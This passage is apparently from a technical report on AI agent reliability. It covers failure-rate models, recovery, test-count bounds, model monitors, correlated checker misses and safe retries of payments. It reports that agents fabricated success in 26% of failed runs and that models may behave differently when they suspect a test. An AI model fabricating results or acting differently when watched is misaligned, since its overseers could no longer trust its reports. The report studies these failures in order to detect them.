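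An analyst can tell which case applies from the ratio of the two horizons, because $\beta$ is below 1 whenever the 50% horizon is more than four times the 80% horizon. METR's figures give a ratio above four for both GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. However, Zhao's fit for GPT-5 gives a $\beta$ of 1.11, which would imply a ratio of about 3.5 instead of METR's 5.5. Two reasonable ways of fitting much the same data can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model.

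Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or consistently on a few. Researchers write pass^k for the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs of a task. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on average. The first has an 80% chance of success on every task, so it passes four runs in a row only 41% of the time. The second always succeeds at four tasks out of five and never at the fifth, so its average pass^4 is still 80%, and its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

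METR runs each task six times. If an agent succeeds in five of the six, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 10/15, or 67%.

Zhao uses pass^2 to look behind the mixture. Two one-hour runs at a constant hazard rate carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. In the example with two kinds of task, the chance of passing two one-hour runs is $(0.99^2+0.5^2)/2=61.5\%$, and so is the chance of passing one two-hour run. For the wider family of curves, the rule is

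$$\text{pass}^2(t)=S(2^{1/a}\,t)$$

Two short runs are safer than one run of twice the length if the failure rate rises within a task ($a > 1$), and riskier if it falls. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every task length.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose results clearly showed a falling failure rate. In the older data release, the results suggested a rising rate for each of the five strongest models. In the newer release, the main analysis suggested a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

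These results depend on assumptions that nobody can check from the data. For example, if a server problem makes several runs of a task fail together, the failure rate will appear to rise more than it does. METR also never tests the same task at two lengths, so a rising rate could mean that mistakes accumulate as an agent works, or only that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard for an AI as a two-hour task. Zhao suggests separating these explanations by testing agents repeatedly on the first part of a task, then on progressively longer parts. Until somebody does that, the owner of an agent has no good reason to assume that six hours without a failure make one less likely in the seventh.

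### Errors that lead to more errors

Experiments on individual steps give more direct evidence of a rising failure rate. In the clearest one, which Wang and colleagues describe, Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, the models became less accurate at later steps. The researchers chose which records contained errors, so task difficulty can't explain the drop in accuracy.

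Lee (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models on Toolathlon, a test of tool use. After a tool call that departed from the task's standard path, the chance that the next call would also depart from it was 22.7 percentage points higher. Wang and colleagues regard this as evidence of cause and effect because the model and task stayed the same. Keeping them the same rules out some other explanations, but an agent that has left the standard path may need several unusual calls to get back, and even sensible ones would count as departures. So the figure measures how far departures persist, which isn't quite the same as how far errors spread.

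This problem is more serious in an older result, where GPT-4 edited code through a harness called SWE-agent. Overall, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Difficult edits are more likely to fail on both the first try and later ones, so some of the drop would appear even if failures had no effect on the model. Difficulty could also explain some of the pattern in the programming chains, where one failure tended to follow another.

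Task difficulty can also mislead people who build failure detectors. Wang and colleagues cite a study of software that predicts from the early part of a run whether the agent will fail. The software scored well, but almost all the comparisons behind its score were between runs of different tasks. It had mostly learned which tasks were hard, so its early predictions were little better than chance when comparing two runs of the same task.

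The experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows that $p^N$ can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. An agent that makes one mistake may perform worse for the rest of the run, because the mistake is now part of its input.

### A million steps without an error

In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had language models complete a task of more than a million steps with no errors. Under the baseline formula, even a 50% chance of doing this requires an error rate below about one in 1.4 million per step, far lower than anyone would expect from a single model.

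The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. According to Wang and colleagues, the method split the task into small pieces, detected errors locally and used voting.

Voting is powerful if errors are rare and independent. Suppose a model gets a step right 99% of the time and the harness takes the majority answer from several attempts:

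| Votes per step | Chance of a wrong majority | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 71% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99% |

With one vote, this model would reach even odds of an error at step 69. With nine, it would probably finish the puzzle.

Few jobs allow this. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi has one right answer, and a model can work it out from the position of the discs and a short rule, without the history of the game. Earlier mistakes never enter its input, which removes the effect that Sinha and colleagues found. The harness can also collect nine answers before it moves a disc. But when an agent has to find out why a customer's payment is missing, the steps aren't known in advance, and what it finds at one step changes what it should do at the next.

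The other condition is that errors are independent, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. One such mistake in the million steps would have spoiled the result. The experiment shows that length alone doesn't make failure inevitable, but it succeeded mostly because people could divide the task into tiny, checkable pieces.

### Recovery matters more than it seems

Wang and colleagues offer a simple model that includes recovery. At each step, a run is in one of three states. It is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains one that could still be fixed, and failed if it is past saving. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$, fails with probability $b$, or stays as it is. A failed run stays failed. The chances for the next step are therefore:

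| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $1-q$ | $q$ | 0 |
| Contaminated | $r$ | $1-r-b$ | $b$ |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Treating this table as a matrix and raising it to the 100th power gives the odds after 100 steps. With $q=0.03$ and $b=0.05$, they are:

| Chance of recovery per step, $r$ | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
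| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% |

Recovery helps because fewer errors end in failure, even though a clean agent makes them just as often. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it fails with probability $b/(b+r)$. With no recovery, every error eventually ends in failure. With $r=0.25$, only one error in six does, because $0.05/0.30$ is one sixth.

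Halving the error rate $q$ also helps, raising survival from 11% to 31% with no recovery. An agent that keeps its old error rate but has a 5% chance of recovering at each step survives equally often. Many teams may find it easier to give an agent that 5% chance of noticing and fixing a mistake than to halve its error rate.

In the top row, more than half of the runs that haven't failed after 100 steps are contaminated, so a monitor that checks only for outright failure would count the contaminated runs as healthy.

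Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and didn't measure them. The model also gives a contaminated run the same chance of recovery at every step, which doesn't seem true of real agents. In the terminal study, many failed runs became unrecoverable almost immediately, while others stayed recoverable for much longer. An analyst with good records could add a fourth state, with a much lower chance of recovery, for runs in which the agent treats an old error as fact.

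### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a team has tested an agent in $n$ runs and seen no failures. If the true failure rate is $\lambda$ per run, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-\lambda)^n$, or about $e^{-\lambda n}$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

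By the statistical rule of three, a team that has seen 300 clean runs and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 clean runs. If each run takes eight hours, that is 240,000 hours of work, or ten days with 1,000 agents running at once. One failure among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about one in 6,300.

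Much lower failure rates are impractical to demonstrate by testing. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 342 years with 1,000 copies. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. To get such low rates, engineers have to rely on the design, for example by removing the permission that makes the accident possible.

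A team can reduce the number of tests it needs by staging the dangerous situation, such as a credential error. If an agent handles 300 staged errors without a wrong deletion, the bound on wrong deletions is 1% per error. If such an error occurs in one run in 50, the bound for this route to a deletion is 1% of one in 50, or one in 5,000 runs. Ordinary testing would need 15,000 runs to establish the same bound. The result depends on the one-in-50 figure being right and excludes wrong deletions unrelated to credentials.

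The rule also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the agent's future work. Running ten tasks 3,000 times each produces 30,000 results but mostly gives information about those ten tasks. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases in METR's data, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. Running a new task therefore usually gives more information than repeating an old one.

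### When a good record stops applying

An agent's failure rate depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete the company's real research tasks without help. In October 2026, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

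Suppose a team gives its agent four monitoring jobs for every coding job of this kind. At OpenAI's rates, the agent would succeed 68% of the time. If the team is pleased with this record and switches to four coding jobs for every monitoring job, the success rate would fall to 36% with the same agent. This is a likely way for a good record to mislead a team, because people tend to give harder work to an agent that has done well.

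OpenAI's figures also provide a check on time horizons. METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, yet months later OpenAI's agents were completing less than half of tasks a quarter of that length. The comparison is loose because the models and the ways of estimating time were different. But METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR warns that most real work is messier. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent can be left alone for 12 hours, or even for the hour or so that an 80% horizon seems to allow.

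Frequent model updates leave little time to build a record of clean runs. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a team that wanted 30,000 clean runs of one version before the next arrived would have to complete about 400 a day. A company could keep using the older version, but that version's faults would remain.

A third problem arises if the model can tell that it is being tested. Every bound in this section assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. If it is more careful when it suspects a test, more clean runs only improve the estimate of how often it fails in tests, and they can't rule out a failure that occurs only when it believes the situation is real.

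Tests can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent fails in real work. In Anthropic's security tests, models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real companies, and believing this may have made them behave worse. An analyst therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse. It would be safer to have people closely examine a random sample of the agent's real work and compare its failure rate with the rate in tests. A large difference would show that the tests are a poor guide, whether or not the agent's suspicion of being tested caused it.

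### Putting a number on the whole risk

Probabilistic risk assessment combines such estimates into a figure for an entire accident. Carlucci and colleagues describe how analysts divide a scenario into steps, give each step a probability and combine the results. The risk organisation SaferAI has done this for criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. It could start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and base its numbers on decades of reports about real attacks. Loss of control over AI agents has no comparable catalogue or record of incidents.

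An ordinary accident with one company's agent lies between these cases. The steps are often clear, but some of their probabilities are guesses, and multiplying them also multiplies the uncertainty. For a wrong deletion like the one at PocketOS, with a hold that lets somebody cancel it, an analyst might believe that an obstacle arises in between one run in 500 and one in 50, that the agent responds with a wrong deletion between one time in 200 and one in 20, and that staff miss between 5% and 50% of wrong deletions. Each range spans a factor of ten, so the chance of a loss per run spans a factor of 1,000, from one in two million to one in 2,000.

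Reporting the whole range is more honest than giving a single figure from the middle, which would hide that the top is a thousand times the bottom. It is also more honest to record which numbers came from tests, which from past incidents and which from somebody's judgement. The analyst can still use the estimate to decide what to measure next. If the company staged 300 wrong deletions and staff missed 15, the miss rate would probably lie between about 3% and 8%. Even with no new data on the model, that one test would lower the top of the range from one in 2,000 to about one in 12,000.

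## Are faults noticed in time?

Agents recover from many of their mistakes, but only once they or someone watching them notices the mistake. A crash, a timeout or an error message reveals a fault immediately, but an agent can build on a wrong number for hours if it's in the right format. A warning that arrives after an agent has sent a payment is too late to stop it, though it can still help someone recover the money.

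### Agents notice error messages better than wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the difference by inserting faults into agents' tools. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as trading, travel booking and file management. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways: the call timed out, the tool was missing, the tool rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. A wrong value might be a number off by 20% to 60%, or a list with one item missing. Later calls worked normally.

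Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. The 58.8% slightly overstates detection, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. They detected the three kinds of error message at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although the three needed different remedies. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result.

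A language model judged from each agent's next message whether it had noticed the fault, so agents that noticed but didn't say so were counted as missing it. The tested models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind the current best. But *PlanBench-XL* (2026) found a similar pattern by checking whether bad values turned up in later tool calls, which doesn't rely on agents mentioning the fault. After faults without an error message, agents reused the bad value in 42.2% of the follow-up cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. Unsurprisingly, no agent used an error message as a value, but some kept looking for tools that needed the failed tool's output.

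Telling agents to be careful may not help much. When Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking two Claude models to check every result, they detected 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without it. This tested only one instruction on one family of models, and an earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that a short warning did help models judging a single output. Reasoning models had a fault detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action more often, but recovered about equally often.

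### Heartbeats and loop detectors

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A separate program, called a watchdog, raises an alarm when the signals stop. If the harness sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds and the watchdog raises an alarm after three are missed, a crash is detected within about a minute and a half. The watchdog should run on a different machine, because a crash that stops the agent could otherwise stop the watchdog too.

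Heartbeats don't measure the quality of the work. In the terminal study by Zhao and colleagues, only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In the other 82%, the agent kept issuing commands, so a watchdog would have classed the run as healthy. The agent that waited for Alex Turner would also have had an uninterrupted heartbeat for all 22 minutes.

The simplest loop detector compares each action with the ones before it and raises an alarm after, say, five identical actions in a row. This would catch an agent that keeps sending the same reply, but exact repeats are uncommon. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault in 12.5% to 22.2% of cases, depending on the fault. They used identical arguments each time in fewer than 2% of cases.

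A detector that ignores the arguments would catch more loops, but it would also stop an agent that was properly reading ten files one after another. Looking for a lack of progress, such as the same tests still failing after 20 more steps, is usually better. The detector also needs a long enough memory, because one of the vending agents made the same four impossible requests five days apart, and a detector that compared only recent actions would have missed this.

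An agent can detect a loop without identifying its cause. In the Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the orchestrator often detected a loop and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in a different form.

### Tests and checks of the real system

A test compares an agent's work with an expected answer, so it can catch a wrong value that looks plausible. The expected answer should come from the user's request or an outside standard, because an agent that writes its own tests can repeat its misreadings in them.

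An environment check gets the facts from the outside system instead of relying on the agent's record. In the run where GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, a command that printed the current folder would have exposed the mistake at step 3, twenty steps before the git error did. A harness can run such checks automatically. After the agent places an order, for example, the harness can look up the order in the supplier's system and compare the quantity with what the agent meant to buy.

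Some checks are built in a way that makes them miss the faults they are meant to catch. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) examines an agent that extracts figures from electronics datasheets. One check in the live service searched the datasheet for the text the agent had quoted. It raised a flag if the search crashed but not if the search failed to find the quotation, so a clean report didn't show that the quoted text was in the datasheet.

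Other rules checked only whether the agent had used its reading tools, so an agent that read the wrong document passed them. In a test with a decoy datasheet, agents stored quotations in 11 runs, none of which appeared in the intended datasheet. Searching that datasheet for the quotations would have flagged all 11 runs, although in five of them the agent had declined to answer anyway.

### Can another model watch the run?

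A model judge reads an agent's record for signs of trouble, including those that no fixed rule covers. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a judge could do this while a run was still going. They cut off 300 failed and 300 successful runs at various points, which gave 2,659 partial runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each partial run without knowing how the full run ended and predicted whether it had already passed lock-in.

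The monitor was right about 82% of the runs it flagged. But it flagged only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when it was given just the task name, and 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements. It mostly flagged failures that had already happened. The median lead time was zero, and only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures were flagged before lock-in.

The requirements helped most with failures that look normal to anyone who doesn't know what the user asked for:

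| Cause of the failure | Flagged with the task name only | Flagged with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of competence | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

The harness already has the user's request, so passing it to the monitor costs little.

The 82% would be lower for an agent that seldom fails, because half of the runs in the experiment were failures. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 runs fail, and the monitor checks each run once. If it catches 28.8% of the failures, it flags about 14 of them. In the experiment, it raised false alarms 2% to 3% of the time on the early parts of successful runs. At a rate of 2.5%, it would also flag about 24 of the 950 successful runs, so fewer than two in five alarms would be real. Checking runs repeatedly would catch more failures but produce more false alarms.

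A newer model would probably do better, and so might a judge with narrower questions. Bi and colleagues break a run into linked steps and ask a model about one possible fault at a time, such as whether an action matches the purpose stated in the step before. On runs with inserted faults, this method was 28% to 54% accurate, depending on the setup, and beat the other methods they tried. But they were diagnosing runs that had already failed, which is easier than predicting a failure partway through.

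### Evidence that agents didn't use

The information that would expose a mistake is often already in the record. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of their 95 failed runs (72%) contained evidence against the agent's false belief before the failure appeared. In 32 of these, the evidence was there when the fault first entered. Agents acted on the evidence in seven of the 68 runs. In another 60 (88%), an agent had it in its input but didn't act on it. The agent never mentioned the evidence in 41 of those runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. In one of the 60, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

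The sample contains only failures, which makes agents look worse than they are. If an agent acts on contradicting evidence and goes on to succeed, its run never enters the sample. The terminal study avoids this problem because it also covers successful runs. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of those successful runs but only 37% of those failed runs.

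The measurement method may explain part of that gap. A successful run never reaches lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond, while in a failed run only the steps before lock-in count. Even so, the failed runs had about as many error signals as the successful ones, so more signals alone would probably not have prevented the failures.

Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee a repair. Wang and colleagues studied 95 runs. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of them, and agents retried, replanned or responded in some other way in 34, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or plan. Kraishan found that agents that noticed a fault recovered somewhat more often after controlling for the kind of fault, but the link was no longer statistically significant after also controlling for the model. An alarm that includes the contradicting evidence would probably help more than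 just an instruction to try again.

### Which controls would have reached the fault?

For each failed run, the model that annotated it for Wang and colleagues also judged which controls would have seen the fault and been able to act on the affected part of the system. It could list several controls per run, and it marked one as the most direct:

| Control | Would have reached the fault | Most direct control |
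|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| A task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checks of the agent's beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule for stalled or endless runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

These figures are judgements about what might have worked, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The 74% for an independent judge is probably the most optimistic. It assumes that a judge that read the evidence would also recognise it, but the monitor in the terminal study missed more than 70% of locked-in runs even when it had the requirements.

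Recording sources was the most direct control in more runs than any other. It would mostly have stopped fabrications, since a harness can block claims that have no source from being stored. Ordinary software can partly enforce this rule by checking that each stored fact points to an actual tool result, but deciding whether the result supports the claim still takes some judgement.

### False reports of success

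An agent's final report is an unreliable guide to whether a run failed. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, claiming a result and backing it with false evidence. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, with the median at lock-in itself, so fabrication was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

Detecting fabrication early would rarely have prevented these runs from failing, but it could stop a person or another agent from relying on the false result. The harness should therefore check whether the task is complete rather than rely on the agent's report. For example, it can send a request to a server the agent says is running, or check the repository for a change the agent says it saved.

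### Why a second checker may add little

When one checker misses too many faults, the obvious remedy is to add another. Call a miss by the first checker $M_1$ and a miss by the second $M_2$. If either checker can raise the alarm, a fault gets through only when both miss it:

$$P(M_1\text{ and }M_2)=P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. But both might read the same misleading summary, or run on the same model and misunderstand the same instruction. This would be a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason.

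Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each checker's misses has a shared cause that defeats both checkers, and that the other misses are independent. If each checker misses a fault with probability $Q$, then

$$P(M_1\text{ and }M_2)\approx\beta Q+\big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2$$

With $Q=0.1$ and $\beta=0.3$, this is $0.03+0.07^2=0.0349$, or about 3.5%. Once the first checker has missed a fault, the second has a 35% chance of missing it too. Further checkers with the same weakness hardly help:

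| Number of checkers | Faults missed if independent | Faults missed if 30% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.00% |

The second checker is still worth having, because it catches almost two thirds of what the first one misses. After that, it is better to make the checkers less alike than to add more. Two checkers that share 10% of their misses let through 1.8% of faults, while four that share 30% let through more. Every extra checker also adds false alarms. If two checkers independently flag 5% of good runs each, together they flag almost 10%.

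### Separate programmers make the same mistakes

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs.

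The versions were very reliable, failing on average about 700 times in a million. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. The shared faults involved versions from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them.

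Algirdas Avižienis, who co-wrote the standard definitions of fault, error and failure, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had not published their own test of whether programs fail independently. A NASA group ran such a test on 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' and also found that the failures weren't independent.

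The reply also shows that redundancy helped to some extent. Groups of three versions failed about 40 times in a million, against 700 for a single version. This is a large improvement, by a factor of about 17, but the groups would have failed only about once in a million if the versions had failed independently.

### Language models share wrong answers

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers use similar designs and overlapping training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

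Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A team that picks two leading models from rival companies therefore can't assume their mistakes will be independent.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often the second model errs when the first one does and can't be used as values of $\beta$. They do help explain why a model judge passes bad work, since a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, and underrated more accurate ones by marking correct answers as wrong. A cheap model that monitors a stronger agent could therefore miss mistakes they share and raise false alarms about good work.

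More recent results from a legal test look even worse for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one. The weaker models in the group probably explain part of the poor result. A multiple-choice question can also have one very tempting wrong option, so the agreement rates may not carry over to open-ended work.

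When agents make the same mistake, their agreement can make the wrong answer look more certain. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hypothetical bank whose five fraud-detection agents are all built on the same base model. Criminals find a phrasing that the model misclassifies, and every agent approves the transactions. The system then reports high confidence because all five agree.

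### Messages that lose their contents

Checkers can also fail together because they depend on the same message. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents in more than 15,000 runs. In the simplest team, a planner instructed a worker, which sent its evidence to a verifier, which passed it to an agent that made the final decision. The researchers called a failure silent if the run continued after the fault with no immediate rejection or stop. About a fifth of the failures with complete detection records (20.7%) were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault:

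| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
| The content was altered | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived again | 10.0% |
| A request never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrived, or arrived after the deadline | 0% |

In one run, the worker's message lost three required pieces of evidence but was still in a valid format, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, and the run counted as a failure only because the task also required the evidence. Some of these silent failures are therefore less serious than a wrong answer. Ordinary software could have caught the missing evidence by checking that every required field was present.

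In another design, the worker also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent. When the copy sent through the verifier was lost, this second path raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points over the single chain. When the fault occurred before the paths divided, the gain was less than one point because both paths lacked the same information. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second path rescued 19% to 27%.

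The second path could also hide faults. In a smaller experiment, every faulty run with two paths succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted bad evidence. An explicit check of the evidence removed these errors. An operator who looked only at final results would not have known that the verifier was failing until the other path failed too.

A team can estimate how often its checkers miss the same faults by planting faults and recording which ones each checker misses. Suppose it plants 500 faults, the first checker misses 50, and the second misses 18 of those 50. The estimate of $P(M_2\mid M_1)$ is then 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 50%. If the second checker misses only 10% of all the planted faults, the team has good evidence that the two share a weakness and can look for it by examining the 18 faults that both missed.

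## How can an agent's work be undone or resumed?

Once someone notices a fault, an agent can retry the action, make a new plan, return to an earlier state, or take another action to offset the first. Even a small chance of recovery at each step greatly improves the odds that a long run succeeds, but the wrong remedy can add a second fault. An agent that repeats a web search loses only a few seconds, but if it repeats a payment, it charges the customer twice.

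### When each remedy is safe

| Remedy | What it does | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Sends the same request again | The first attempt did nothing, a repeat changes nothing, or the service recognises repeats |
| Replanning | Chooses new steps from the current state | The new plan drops the belief that caused the fault and allows for what has already changed |
| Rollback | Restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state | The checkpoint is older than the fault and covers everything that has changed since |
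| Compensation | Takes a new action to offset an earlier one, such as a refund | An offsetting action exists, it succeeds, and people can accept what it leaves behind |

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a support ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, so an agent that isn't sure whether it closed a ticket can close it again. Adding a comment isn't idempotent, because repeating it leaves two comments.

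Replanning doesn't undo the changes an agent has already made. If it replans after editing three of ten files, the new plan has to start with those three files already edited. Rolling back to a checkpoint would restore the old versions, if the checkpoint still exists. The harness should keep checkpoints where the agent can't delete them, unlike the backups that PocketOS lost along with its database.

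### A trip that fails at the third step

Compensation comes from database research. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem split a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and paired the steps with actions that offset them. If a step fails, the system runs the offsetting actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose an agent has to book a flight ($T_1$), a hotel ($T_2$) and a car ($T_3$), and the trip is useless without all three. The airline and the hotel accept, but the car company has no cars left. If $C_1$ cancels the flight and $C_2$ cancels the hotel, the saga is

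$$T_1\rightarrow T_2\rightarrow T_3\text{ fails}\rightarrow C_2\rightarrow C_1$$

The traveller ends up with no bookings, but some effects remain. The airline may keep a \$40 fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime. A careful designer would put the step that is hardest to undo last. If the flight is non-refundable, for example, the agent should reserve the hotel and the car before buying the ticket.

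Compensation can also fail. If the hotel's cancellation page is down, the harness has to record that $C_2$ is still outstanding and retry it later, or the traveller will pay for a room they won't use.

This example was easy because the car company clearly refused the request. If the request had timed out, the agent wouldn't know whether it had booked a car. Cancelling the hotel and the flight might then leave the traveller with a car booking but no flight or hotel.

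### What agents make harder

Ordinary software has used all these remedies for decades, but Wang and colleagues explain why they work less well for agents. When a conventional program retries, it usually sends the saved request again. An agent's model writes a new request, which may have different wording or even a different amount, so a service that checks for exact repeats may not recognise it as a retry.

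An agent's saved state also includes its beliefs, so even a perfectly restored checkpoint can bring back the false belief that caused the failure.

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint does not undo its effects on outside services. If the agent emails a customer and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the email, the customer still has the message but the agent's record no longer mentions it, so the agent may well send it again.

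### A payment with no confirmation

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renews a subscription for \$1,200. The payment service charges the customer, but the network drops the reply, so the agent sees only a timeout. *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (2026) makes the general point that an acknowledgement is only what the caller heard, which may differ from what the other side did.

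With blind retry, the agent sends the request again and the customer pays \$2,400. The same retry would have been correct if the network had lost the original request instead of the reply. The agent can't tell these cases apart because it gets the same timeout in both.

An idempotency key prevents a retried request from charging twice, if the service supports such keys. The harness attaches a label, such as "renewal-99-December", to the first request, and the service stores the label with the result. If a second request has the same label, the service returns the stored result without charging again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a test service that follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, so it rejects a repeated key if the request details differ. This rule suits agents because it also catches a model that changes the amount on its second try.

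The agent could instead ask the service what happened. It lists the customer's recent charges, moves on if it finds the \$1,200, and sends the request again if it doesn't. This works when the reply was lost, but not when the service is still processing the original request:

- At 0 seconds, the agent sends the payment request.
- At 30 seconds, the request times out.
- At 35 seconds, the agent lists the charges and finds none.
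- At 40 seconds, it sends the request again, and the service charges the customer.
- At 90 seconds, the service finishes processing the original request and charges the customer again.

The number of charges therefore depends on both the remedy and what really happened:

| Remedy | Request never arrived | Reply was lost | Request still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
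| Ask, then retry if there is no charge | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Li proves that checking alone cannot fix the last case. Suppose an agent always completes the payment within time $T$ when the original request is lost. It must then send a second request before $T$. If the original request is instead delayed beyond $T$, the agent sees exactly the same things, so it still sends a second request and the customer pays twice.

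The proof leaves the agent one option. If the service guarantees that it finishes or drops every request within a time $\Delta$, and new charges appear in its list within a further time $\lambda$, the agent can wait until $\Delta+\lambda$ after the original request and then check the list for the charge. Few services publish such a limit.

### How often do agents repeat an action?

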